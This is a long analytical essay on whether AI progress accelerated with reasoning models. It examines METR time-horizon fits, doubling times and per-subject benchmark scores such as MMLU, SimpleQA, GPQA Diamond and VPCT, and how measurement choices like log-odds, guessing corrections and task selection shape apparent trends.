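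WeirdML is a poor control for the ECI because it has different subject matter, stricter conditions and fewer early models, and any of these could explain why it shows no acceleration. It may also show a jump at o1-preview, which would count against Lewis's argument, since a change in the mix of benchmarks can't cause a jump within one fixed set of tasks. The argument would be stronger if it used several long-lived benchmarks whose content stayed the same. If they consistently showed a constant pace while combined indices accelerated, the changing content of the indices would become the most likely cause.

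### What a test on other subjects would need

Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers deliberately targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a machine can easily check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be less general than it looks. This description fits the ECI better by effective weight than by number of benchmarks, most of which cover other subjects.

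Epoch AI would like to include other subjects but says that few benchmarks cover a long enough series of models. The ECI frontier rose by 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI separates models well over only about a third of that range, while WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, does so over nearly all of it. For most subjects, researchers would have to link several tests of increasing difficulty, as Epoch AI did for mathematics. To do this well, they would need results for individual questions.

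They would also need a long record from before September 2024. If n models are evenly spaced over T years and their scores typically stray from the trend by s, the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12(n-1)}{n(n+1)}}$$

With three models spread over one year and a scatter of 1.5 points, the error in the estimated rate of improvement is 2.1 points a year. Testing six models from the same year would reduce it only to 1.8, while spreading three models over two years would reduce it to 1.1. Results from 2022 or early 2023 would therefore help more than extra results from 2024.

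The questions should ideally date from before reasoning models, so that nobody could have chosen them with those models in mind. If the answers need a human or AI judge, the same judge should mark old and new models, because a stricter or more generous judge would create a level shift of its own. Researchers can still run many, but not all, older models under today's conditions. *WeirdML* omits Gemini 1.0 Ultra because Google no longer offers access to it.

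## METR's time horizons in software and in other subjects

METR's time horizon has the longest record of the four measures that Epoch AI compared, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. Only the mathematics index and WeirdML cover a narrower mix of subjects. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each one has succeeded. An acceleration in this measure is therefore evidence about computer work that a program can check, and only indirect evidence about anything else.

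### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. They have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time.

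The AI model then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The slope β sets how much each doubling of task length lowers the odds. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but human time fixes the difficulty of each task in advance.

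Suppose a model solves 8 of 10 tasks that take people 15 minutes, and 3 of 10 that take two hours. With only two task lengths, the best-fitting curve passes through both success rates, which gives a β of 0.74 and a horizon of 55 minutes. If the model had solved one more of the two-hour tasks, its horizon would be 75 minutes. A few tasks can also affect horizons in the real data. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in METR's original set that last between one and four hours, the range that included the horizons of the best models of 2025.

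A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the doubling time changed

In March 2025, METR originally estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The growth rates in the last column follow from the new doubling times.

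| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The first row for Time Horizon 1.1 borrows the original estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.)

On both task sets, later start dates give a faster pace. That is consistent with a change in slope, but it gives little evidence of when the change happened. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. On that reading, progress sped up gradually after reasoning models arrived.

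The revision also shows how much the choice of tasks matters within a single subject. Both versions include GPT-4's November 2023 release and GPT-5, which was released 640 days later.

| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doublings between them | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Days per doubling | 159 | 109 |

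Measured in doublings, the gap between the same two models is almost 50% larger on the new tasks. Some of the increase is noise, since GPT-5's interval on the new tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and a small part comes from new testing software. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### Equal ratios of time, unequal steps in difficulty

Doubling times are comparable across years only if each doubling of human time is about equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing a nonlinear relation between human time and AI difficulty. In the fitted relation, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes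 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This result is an example of a broader objection in *General capability*, that AI measures lack a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of progress.

Frontier models crossed most of the flat stretch in the months when reasoning models arrived. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. Because the stretch is flat, a moderate gain in ability could have produced a large increase in the time horizon.

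The unevenness of the scale can't account for everything that followed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in the January estimates, up from an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon therefore doubled about every 113 days, and all of that growth was above the flat stretch. The unevenness is a good reason to doubt the size of the initial jump, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress stayed faster than the original seven-month trend.

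Errors in the human times affect the trend less. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and progress look too slow.

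### The limits of the longest horizons

METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. The 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

Small choices in the analysis have larger effects near the ceiling. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that correcting a mistake in the statistical penalty had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction affected older models less, so it changed the trend as well as the level. The January figures above predate it.

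The highest estimate on these tasks is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns on its page that measurements above that length are unreliable. The result is good evidence that the horizon had passed a working day, but it does little to establish how far beyond.

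*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) compares the time horizons of eight later frontier models in METR's data with a forecast from the earlier ones. All eight exceeded the forecast, with a median of 3.6 times the predicted horizon, or almost two doublings ahead. Changes in the task mix and the selection of models may have contributed to the gap, according to the paper.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

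### Horizons in other subjects

Calculating a time horizon requires only a human time and a success rate for each task, so in principle the method works for any subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies it to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's driver-assistance system. METR ran almost no new experiments for the paper. It used published scores and assigned human times based on whatever information it could find, which varied a great deal in quality.

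| Subject | Source of scores | Basis for human times |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Mock AIME | The exam's time limit and estimated success rates |
| Easier mathematics | MATH | A METR researcher's own attempts at 28 problems |
| Programming contests | LiveCodeBench | A rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | Estimates that OpenAI collected for engineers who know the code |
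| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Two experts' time estimates for each question |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Simulated robot tasks | RLBench | Length of demonstrations |
| Video questions | Video-MME | Length of the video |
| Driving | Tesla FSD Tracker | Distance between driver takeovers, converted to time |

METR's time estimates for mathematics questions depend heavily on these assumptions. Mock AIME allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, so the questions range from about 5 to 24 minutes. METR then allowed for failure by counting the total time people would spend until one of them succeeded. It put a fairly strong contestant's chance of solving the last question at 10%, which raises that question's length from 24 minutes to about four hours. If METR had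 used top contestants as the reference, the same AI model would have a much shorter horizon.

For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for lucky guesses, as Epoch AI did for WeirdML. Many leaderboards publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope β. For these, METR set β to 0.6, its average on the software tasks, and chose the h that reproduced the score. This assumption affects the size of a jump. If every task on a benchmark lasts 30 minutes and a model improves from 50% to 80%, its horizon rises from 30 minutes to about two and a half hours with a β of 0.6. With a β of 1.2, it rises only to 67 minutes, which is half as many doublings. METR found that the approximate method exaggerated the growth on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6.

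The results cover models up to the first half of 2025.

| Subject | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Driving | Different method | About 20 months |
| Video questions | No meaningful horizon | None |

Within the first group, Mock AIME had a doubling time of about three months. The gap for computer use implies a horizon between half a minute and five minutes. Clumsy mouse control may explain part of that gap, since OSWorld found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text.

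The method doesn't work for video because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would reflect the questions more than the model. METR excluded benchmarks on which the slope, β, was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. With a slope that low, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

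METR found no subject in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is some evidence that fast growth extends beyond its own software tasks, although the subjects at the front of the table also have easily checked answers. The results don't show whether progress changed when reasoning models arrived, because METR gave one doubling time per subject, and most of the records can't support separate estimates for before and after.

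| Subject | Record around September 2024 |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Models from 2019 onwards, on both sides of the date |
| Competition mathematics | Early models are present but solve very few questions |
| Science questions | Both sides, but length stops predicting success for the best models |
| Programming contests | Starts with Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024 |
| Software repair | Leaves out o1 and o3 |
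| Computer use | Mostly overall scores, with an assumed slope |
| Video questions | No frontier models after Gemini 1.5 |
| Driving | No language models with reasoning training |

Only METR's software tasks have a long enough record to measure a change with much confidence. The mathematics results show a large rise, but the estimate of the earlier pace depends on a handful of correct answers. The study does not really test for a change in images, computer use or driving. METR notes that benchmark makers may choose subjects in which they expect progress soon, so even the broad pattern of fast growth may partly reflect that choice. METR's current page still refers to this study for subjects other than software.

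### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

If reasoning training caused the faster growth, the growth may last only as long as that training keeps improving. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, built this idea into a model of METR's data. They treat a horizon as the product of a base ability b and a boost from reasoning r, each of which depends on the release date d:

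$$h(d) = \gamma_1 \, b(d) \, \bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr)$$

For models without reasoning, the second factor is 1. In the main version, b and r both follow S-shaped curves, which climb exponentially at first and then level off. If γ₂r is 2 when reasoning models arrive, the horizon triples at once, which is a level shift. As r grows, the horizon climbs faster than it would from base ability alone, which looks like a slope change until r levels off.

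Ge and colleagues fitted the model to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The base curve reached its inflection point, where growth in minutes stops speeding up, on 21 November 2024. The reasoning curve was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened, unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Ge and colleagues consider both this forecast and continued exponential growth plausible.

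Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error in minutes. Their model with two S-curves had an error of 204, METR's exponential had 340, and a single S-curve had 27. The single S-curve's inflection point was in June 2025, which had already passed. This comparison favours whichever curve passes closest to the newest models, because a 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts about 1,000 times as much as a 20% miss on the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves came from different fitting methods and their model has more parameters.

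The split between the base and reasoning factors is also hard to check. The last model in the data that certainly had no reasoning training is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection of the base curve. After that, the data show almost only the product of the two factors, so separating them depends on the assumed shapes of the curves.

Their supporting theorem covers less than the fitted model. It proves that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially, then more slowly, then levels off. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve's growth rate falls from start to finish, so the product's growth rate does too. The theorem can explain how exponential growth ends, but an acceleration in 2024 has to come from the fitted model's term that switches reasoning on.

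On its page, METR argues against such forecasts in general, because it sees no sign of slowing in the horizons and because tiny changes in data from only the early part of an S-curve can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' results illustrate the second point, since their two S-shaped models give turning points a year apart.

Later results contradict the forecast. At one doubling every 196 days, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to about 5 hours by May 2026, or 8 hours with the 55% increase that the new tasks gave GPT-5's time horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's interval begins at 8.5 hours, so the predictions of both the exponential and the two-curve model were too low even before the predicted plateau. The exponential growth in METR's November update is also evidence against a levelling-off in July, at least on checkable tasks.

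Base ability doesn't seem to have stalled either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, on a separate set of tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A forecast based on models up to April 2026 had put the median at 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate for Astra is rough because it had nearly saturated the tasks. Also, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turning off the written reasoning doesn't undo the training behind it. If that training also improves direct answers, base and reasoning ability are not separate factors, as they are in the model that multiplies them.

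## Knowledge, language and image benchmarks

METR's comparison of subjects couldn't show whether progress on images changed when reasoning models arrived, and it left out factual recall. Ordinary benchmark scores can provide some of the missing evidence. Since reasoning training works best on tasks with checkable answers, an index made mostly of knowledge, language and image tests should rise more smoothly through late 2024 than an index of mathematics and coding.

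The scores support only part of this claim. Reasoning added little to factual recall, and scores on some older language tests barely changed, mainly because models had almost solved them. But scores rose sharply on graduate-level science and common-sense puzzles, and exam scores in many languages went up at once. Progress on images varied by test. Even factual recall rose unevenly, although its largest jumps had little to do with reasoning.

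### Scores before and after o1

The table below gives the best available score in each of three periods. It shows each gain in percentage points and then in log-odds, using the earlier conversion for the DeepSeek pair but without the slope.

| Test | First score | Best before o1 | Best in the year after | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.7% (Nov 2023) | 88.7% (Aug 2024) | 93.3% (Apr 2025) | +4.0 / +0.35 | +4.6 / +0.57 |
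| MMLU-Pro | 63.7% (Nov 2023) | 76.1% (Jun 2024) | 84.0% (Jan 2025) | +12.4 / +0.60 | +7.9 / +0.50 |
| SimpleQA | 23.5% (Mar 2024) | 40.1% (Aug 2024) | 62.5% (Feb 2025) | +16.6 / +0.78 | +22.4 / +0.91 |
| DROP | 83.2% (Nov 2023) | 87.1% (Jun 2024) | 90.2% (Dec 2024) | +3.9 / +0.31 | +3.1 / +0.31 |
| MMLU in 14 other languages | – | 81.0% (Aug 2024) | 87.7% (Dec 2024) | – | +6.7 / +0.51 |
| SimpleBench | 24% (Mar 2024) | 28% (Jun 2024) | 62% (Jun 2025) | +4 / +0.21 | +34 / +1.43 |
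| MMMU | – | 69.1% (GPT-4o) | 78.2% (o1) | – | +9.1 / +0.47 |
| VPCT | – | 34% (Jul 2024) | 66% (Aug 2025) | – | +32 / +1.33 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (Jul 2023) | 54% (Jun 2024) | 87% (Jul 2025) | +19 / +0.78 | +33 / +1.74 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and DROP tests reading comprehension. SimpleBench contains common-sense problems that people find easy. MMMU contains university-level questions with images, and VPCT tests whether a model understands simple physical scenes in pictures.

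The scores for MMLU, SimpleQA and DROP come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table that the company updated until July 2025. The first two MMLU-Pro scores are from CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks*, which credits them to the benchmark's developers, and the third is DeepSeek's score for R1. The scores for other languages come from OpenAI's o1 system card, and the MMMU scores come from its September 2024 announcement. The remaining three series come from Epoch AI, which ran GPQA itself and collected the other two from public leaderboards.

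As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME, switching between testers can create a false jump. Epoch AI measured o1-preview at 50% on GPQA, while OpenAI reported 73.3%. A series that switched from Epoch AI's 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's figure for o1-preview would show a gain of 19 points, but Epoch AI's own runs show a loss of 4. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI got 55%, with an error of about 3 points over 16 runs. A wider comparison by Epoch AI found that most developers' GPQA scores were close to its own, so differences this large are unusual.

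### Why points and log-odds disagree

An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 90% only to 96%. A steady rise in log-odds therefore looks like a slowdown in percentage points as the score nears the maximum.

On MMLU-Pro, the best score rose by 12.4 points in the seven months before June 2024, by 7.9 in the next seven months, and by 5.8 in the ten months after that. The last gain brought it to 89.8%, scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*. Between the first period and the last, the monthly gain fell by about two-thirds in points but only by about a third in log-odds. The gains did not accelerate on either measure when reasoning models arrived.

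Reasoning still mattered on this test. R1 scored 8.1 points higher than its counterpart V3, which scored just below the June 2024 record, so R1 beat that record by almost as much. If progress would otherwise have slowed, reasoning can contribute substantially even when the frontier rises smoothly, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

On MMLU, progress sped up clearly in log-odds but only slightly in percentage points. GPT-4o scored 4.0 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, and o3 scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-4o. Each gain took eight or nine months. In log-odds, the second gain was 1.6 times as large as the first, because o3 made 41% fewer errors than GPT-4o, whereas GPT-4o made only 26% fewer than GPT-4 Turbo.

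Log-odds have a weakness near the maximum because they assume a perfect score is possible. If faulty questions limited MMLU scores to 95%, one would have to replace 1 − s with 0.95 − s. The gains would then be 0.54 and 1.36, with the later gain 2.5 times the earlier one. A small change in the assumed ceiling can therefore turn a modest acceleration into a large one.

### Factual recall

SimpleQA is the best benchmark for finding a subject in which reasoning helps little, because GPT-4o left so much room for improvement. In OpenAI's public table, o1 answered 42.6% of the questions correctly, only 2.5 points more than GPT-4o. The o1 system card shows a larger difference, with 38% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1. Even that is a gain of only 0.37 in log-odds, compared with about 1.0 between the same two models on GPQA.

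The gain is small partly because the questions mostly test recall. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the benchmark and classified only 3.7% of the remaining 1,000 questions as requiring reasoning, such as calculating the difference between two dates. A model that never learned a footballer's middle name usually can't work it out by reasoning. Models with search tools answer nearly all the questions correctly.

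The best SimpleQA score jumped after o1, but the jump came from GPT-4.5, which has no reasoning training. GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%, while o3, released two months later, scored 49.4%. Counting only reasoning models, the table shows a gain of 9.3 points in the year after o1. The next large gain was between two reasoning models. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a similar gain on another recall test, where Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best model by 14 points.

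An index heavy in factual recall would therefore have risen in steps, but mostly at different times from a mathematics index. Recall scores also still have room to improve, as the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a recall test from 2026, is 68%.

How researchers choose questions affects the size of these steps. Haas and colleagues kept questions that were difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This lowered GPT-4o's combined score, which averages its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, from 38.4 to 34.9. The score of o3, which was not used in the selection, rose from 50.0 to 51.9, so the gap between the two models grew from 11.6 points to 17.0. The original SimpleQA probably exaggerates the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o in the same way, because its makers chose questions that were hard for GPT-4.

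Models also differ in how often they guess. Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and scored 19.2% overall, but it was right on 54.1% of those it attempted, about the same share as GPT-5. GPT-5 mini scored lower than the older o4-mini, also because it guessed less often. If developers train newer models to decline to answer more often when unsure, recall scores can flatten or fall over time even as the models' knowledge grows.

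In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction to SimpleQA Verified telling models to guess, and retired the scores measured without it. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions under the old wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. The new instruction cut the average share of questions declined from 15% to under 1%. This makes later comparisons fairer, but old and new scores should not be combined in one series.

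### Language tests with little room left

DROP has the smoothest record in the table, with a gain of 0.31 in log-odds on each side of o1. This is weak evidence about language, however, because changing a model's thinking level can move its score by more than the best score has risen since 2023. In OpenAI's table, o3 scored 80.6% at its default thinking level and 89.8% at the high level, a difference of 9.2 points. OpenAI considers DROP saturated for its newer models.

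Saturation can keep benchmark scores from rising much, even in mathematics, the subject that reasoning training improves most. On MGSM, a set of school-level mathematics problems in several languages, GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.1% in November 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91.6% in June 2024, and o3 92.3% in April 2025. Small gains on language tests where models already scored about 90% therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that reasoning doesn't help with language.

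Such tests smooth a plain average, but an item response index could still jump even if they made up much of its list.

### Common sense and other languages

The best SimpleBench scores were still far below the maximum in 2024, and they jumped. The best score rose from 24% to 28% between March and June 2024. In September, o1-preview scored 42%, and by June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 62%. In log-odds, the best score rose about twice as fast after June 2024 as before, although the earlier rate is based on less than four months of data.

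Reasoning wasn't the only cause of higher scores on SimpleBench. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length, scored 41%, almost the same as o1-preview. But R1 scored 31% and V3 only 19%, so reasoning training seems to have helped there. Small reasoning models gained little; o1-mini tied with GPT-4o at 18%. SimpleBench also uses problems chosen to be difficult for the models of the time, which leaves new models more room to score higher.

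MMLU scores in other languages also rose at once. OpenAI paid professionals to translate the exam into 14 languages, then tested GPT-4o and o1 on the same questions. These four rows show how the starting score affects the two measures of the gain.

| Language | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7% | 92.3% | +3.6 | +0.42 |
| Spanish | 84.9% | 89.9% | +5.0 | +0.46 |
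| Swahili | 77.1% | 85.4% | +8.3 | +0.55 |
| Yoruba | 62.0% | 75.4% | +13.4 | +0.63 |

The gain in Yoruba was almost four times the gain in English when measured in points, but only 1.5 times when measured in log-odds. Most of Yoruba's apparent advantage came from having more room to improve, though a smaller advantage remains.

These results don't show whether the pace changed, because the comparison starts with GPT-4o. OpenAI's earlier multilingual scores for GPT-4 used machine translations, so they aren't directly comparable. Later scores do suggest that the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was large. It was 0.51 in log-odds over about four months. By 2026, more than a year after o1, the highest score that LLM Stats listed for the multilingual exam was 92.7%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 0.58 in log-odds above o1.

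MMLU has since become too easy to show much about reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a shorter multilingual version, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.7% without reasoning, half a percentage point below the top score.

### Images

OpenAI's first results suggested that reasoning helped with images from the start. o1 scored 9.1 points higher than GPT-4o on MMMU and 10.1 points higher on MathVista, which combines mathematics with pictures. Both gains equal 0.47 in log-odds, slightly more than the gain on the English MMLU. But many questions of this kind depend on academic knowledge or calculation as well as on seeing the image. Artificial Analysis says a later version, MMMU-Pro, removes shortcuts and guessing strategies, so a higher score on the original MMMU doesn't necessarily mean that a model sees better.

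Scores rose later on VPCT, which depends less on academic knowledge. A model has to predict which of three buckets a falling ball will land in, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Release | VPCT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 34% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 40% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 37% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 45% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 52% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 58% |
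| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 33% |

The first full reasoning model did no better than GPT-4o. Scores first rose clearly with o3 and o4-mini, seven months after o1-preview. By then, OpenAI had begun training its models to reason about images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in the same week as GPT-5, still performed no better than chance. An index could therefore show a jump in September 2024, in April 2025 or not at all, depending on which image test and developer's models it included.

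None of these image benchmarks has enough scores from before o1 to establish how fast models were improving then. On MMMU, one developer's scores for two models can show a jump but not a change in the rate of improvement. On VPCT, adding scores from older models might not help much, because those models would probably just guess.

Image tests have remained further from saturation than text tests. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham judges that visual and spatial reasoning still lags behind reasoning about text but is improving rapidly. His benchmarking team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each one. The best models got about 40% right. An index that replaces saturated text tests with tests like this one will depend more on images, whatever its original mix.

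### GPQA Diamond and the choice of label

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields get only 34%, even with web access. AI models' scores on it behaved more like those on a mathematics test, although it looks like a knowledge test. In a conversation published as Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham recalls a "big spike around o1". From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that it is a knowledge test, because its makers chose questions that generalists can't solve.

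OpenAI published scores for each subject in the test. The percentages imply that the test has 19 questions in biology, 93 in chemistry and 86 in physics.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | +7.6 | +0.34 | 3% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | +24.5 | +1.00 | 43% |
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | +33.3 | +2.17 | 54% |

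The overall score rose by 26.7 points. With equal numbers of questions in each subject, it would have risen by 21.8, so the mix of subjects affects the jump even within a single benchmark. The biology result is uncertain because each biology question is worth more than 5 points, but the difference between chemistry and physics is less uncertain. Physics problems often require a calculation, which may be why o1 gained most there.

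Among other models, too, better factual recall does not always go with a higher GPQA score. In OpenAI's public table, o3-mini answered 13.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, a third of GPT-4o's score, but got 74.9% on GPQA compared with GPT-4o's 53.1%. GPT-4.5 was far better at recall than either, and still scored lower than o3-mini on GPQA, at 69.5%. GPQA does require knowledge, since GPT-4.5 scored higher on it than GPT-4o without reasoning training, but a model can make up for limited recall by reasoning well.

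The apparent jump in "knowledge" depends on which benchmarks are classified as knowledge tests. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose by 3.1 points on MMLU, 2.5 on SimpleQA, 22.6 on GPQA and 20.5 on MATH. OpenAI used a 500-problem sample of MATH for o1. The next table averages these gains under two classifications.

| GPQA counts as | Knowledge | Mathematics and reasoning | Index with half its weight on each |
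|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +9.4 | +20.5 | +15.0 |
| Reasoning | +2.8 | +21.6 | +12.2 |

Moving one test to a different subject makes the gain in mathematics and reasoning almost eight times as large as the gain in knowledge, instead of about twice as large. The move also changes the total gain of an index that gives each subject a fixed weight, as in the last column, but it would not change an index that counted all four tests equally.

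MMLU-Pro is also hard to classify as a test of either knowledge or reasoning. Artificial Analysis describes it as having "deeper reasoning requirements" than MMLU, and CodeSOTA lists it among reasoning benchmarks. According to subject counts from Chen, one of its developers, history and philosophy together account for 880 of the 12,032 questions, or 7%, and none of the 5,222 questions added to those from MMLU are in either subject. LLM Stats lists the multilingual MMLU under language, mathematics and reasoning. A comparison of "knowledge" with "reasoning" can therefore depend on which publisher's labels are used.

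Correcting GPQA for guessing, as Epoch AI did for WeirdML, also changes its apparent acceleration. Each question has four options, so the guessing rate is 25%, and the frontier scores of 35%, 54% and 87% become 13%, 39% and 83%. The gains in log-odds are then 1.41 before o1 and 2.02 after it, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 2.2 without the correction. If the starting score were 31%, the level of GPT-4 in June 2023, the corrected gains would be almost equal, so the acceleration over two full years is quite sensitive to a few correct guesses in 2023. SimpleBench is also multiple-choice and started from low scores, so the same correction would reduce its acceleration as well.

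The jump when reasoning models arrived is better established. In Epoch AI's runs, the record score rose from 54% in June 2024 to 77% for o1 in December. After correcting for guessing, this six-month gain is 1.28, nearly as much as the gain over the preceding year.

GPQA scores could show this step because they still had room to rise. The benchmark has since saturated: GPT-6 Astra has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%, and Vals AI, an independent tester, no longer runs the benchmark on new models (*GPQA Diamond*). A future advance in scientific reasoning would barely move the GPQA line, just as o1 barely moved the line for MGSM.

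### Which answers people prefer

Most of these tests use questions with a single correct answer, so they are poor measures of writing, advice or conversation. Human preference ratings can cover such work. In September 2024, OpenAI showed human trainers anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts in several fields. The trainers strongly preferred o1-preview in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it in some language tasks. These results fit the expected pattern better than many of the benchmark scores do.

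Preference comparisons also avoid the ceiling that limited gains on MMLU and DROP, because raters can still prefer one of two correct answers. But raters may respond to length, tone or layout as well as ability, and developers can train for these qualities separately. This makes it hard to interpret gains such as R1's on AlpacaEval, which came mostly from the final training stage.

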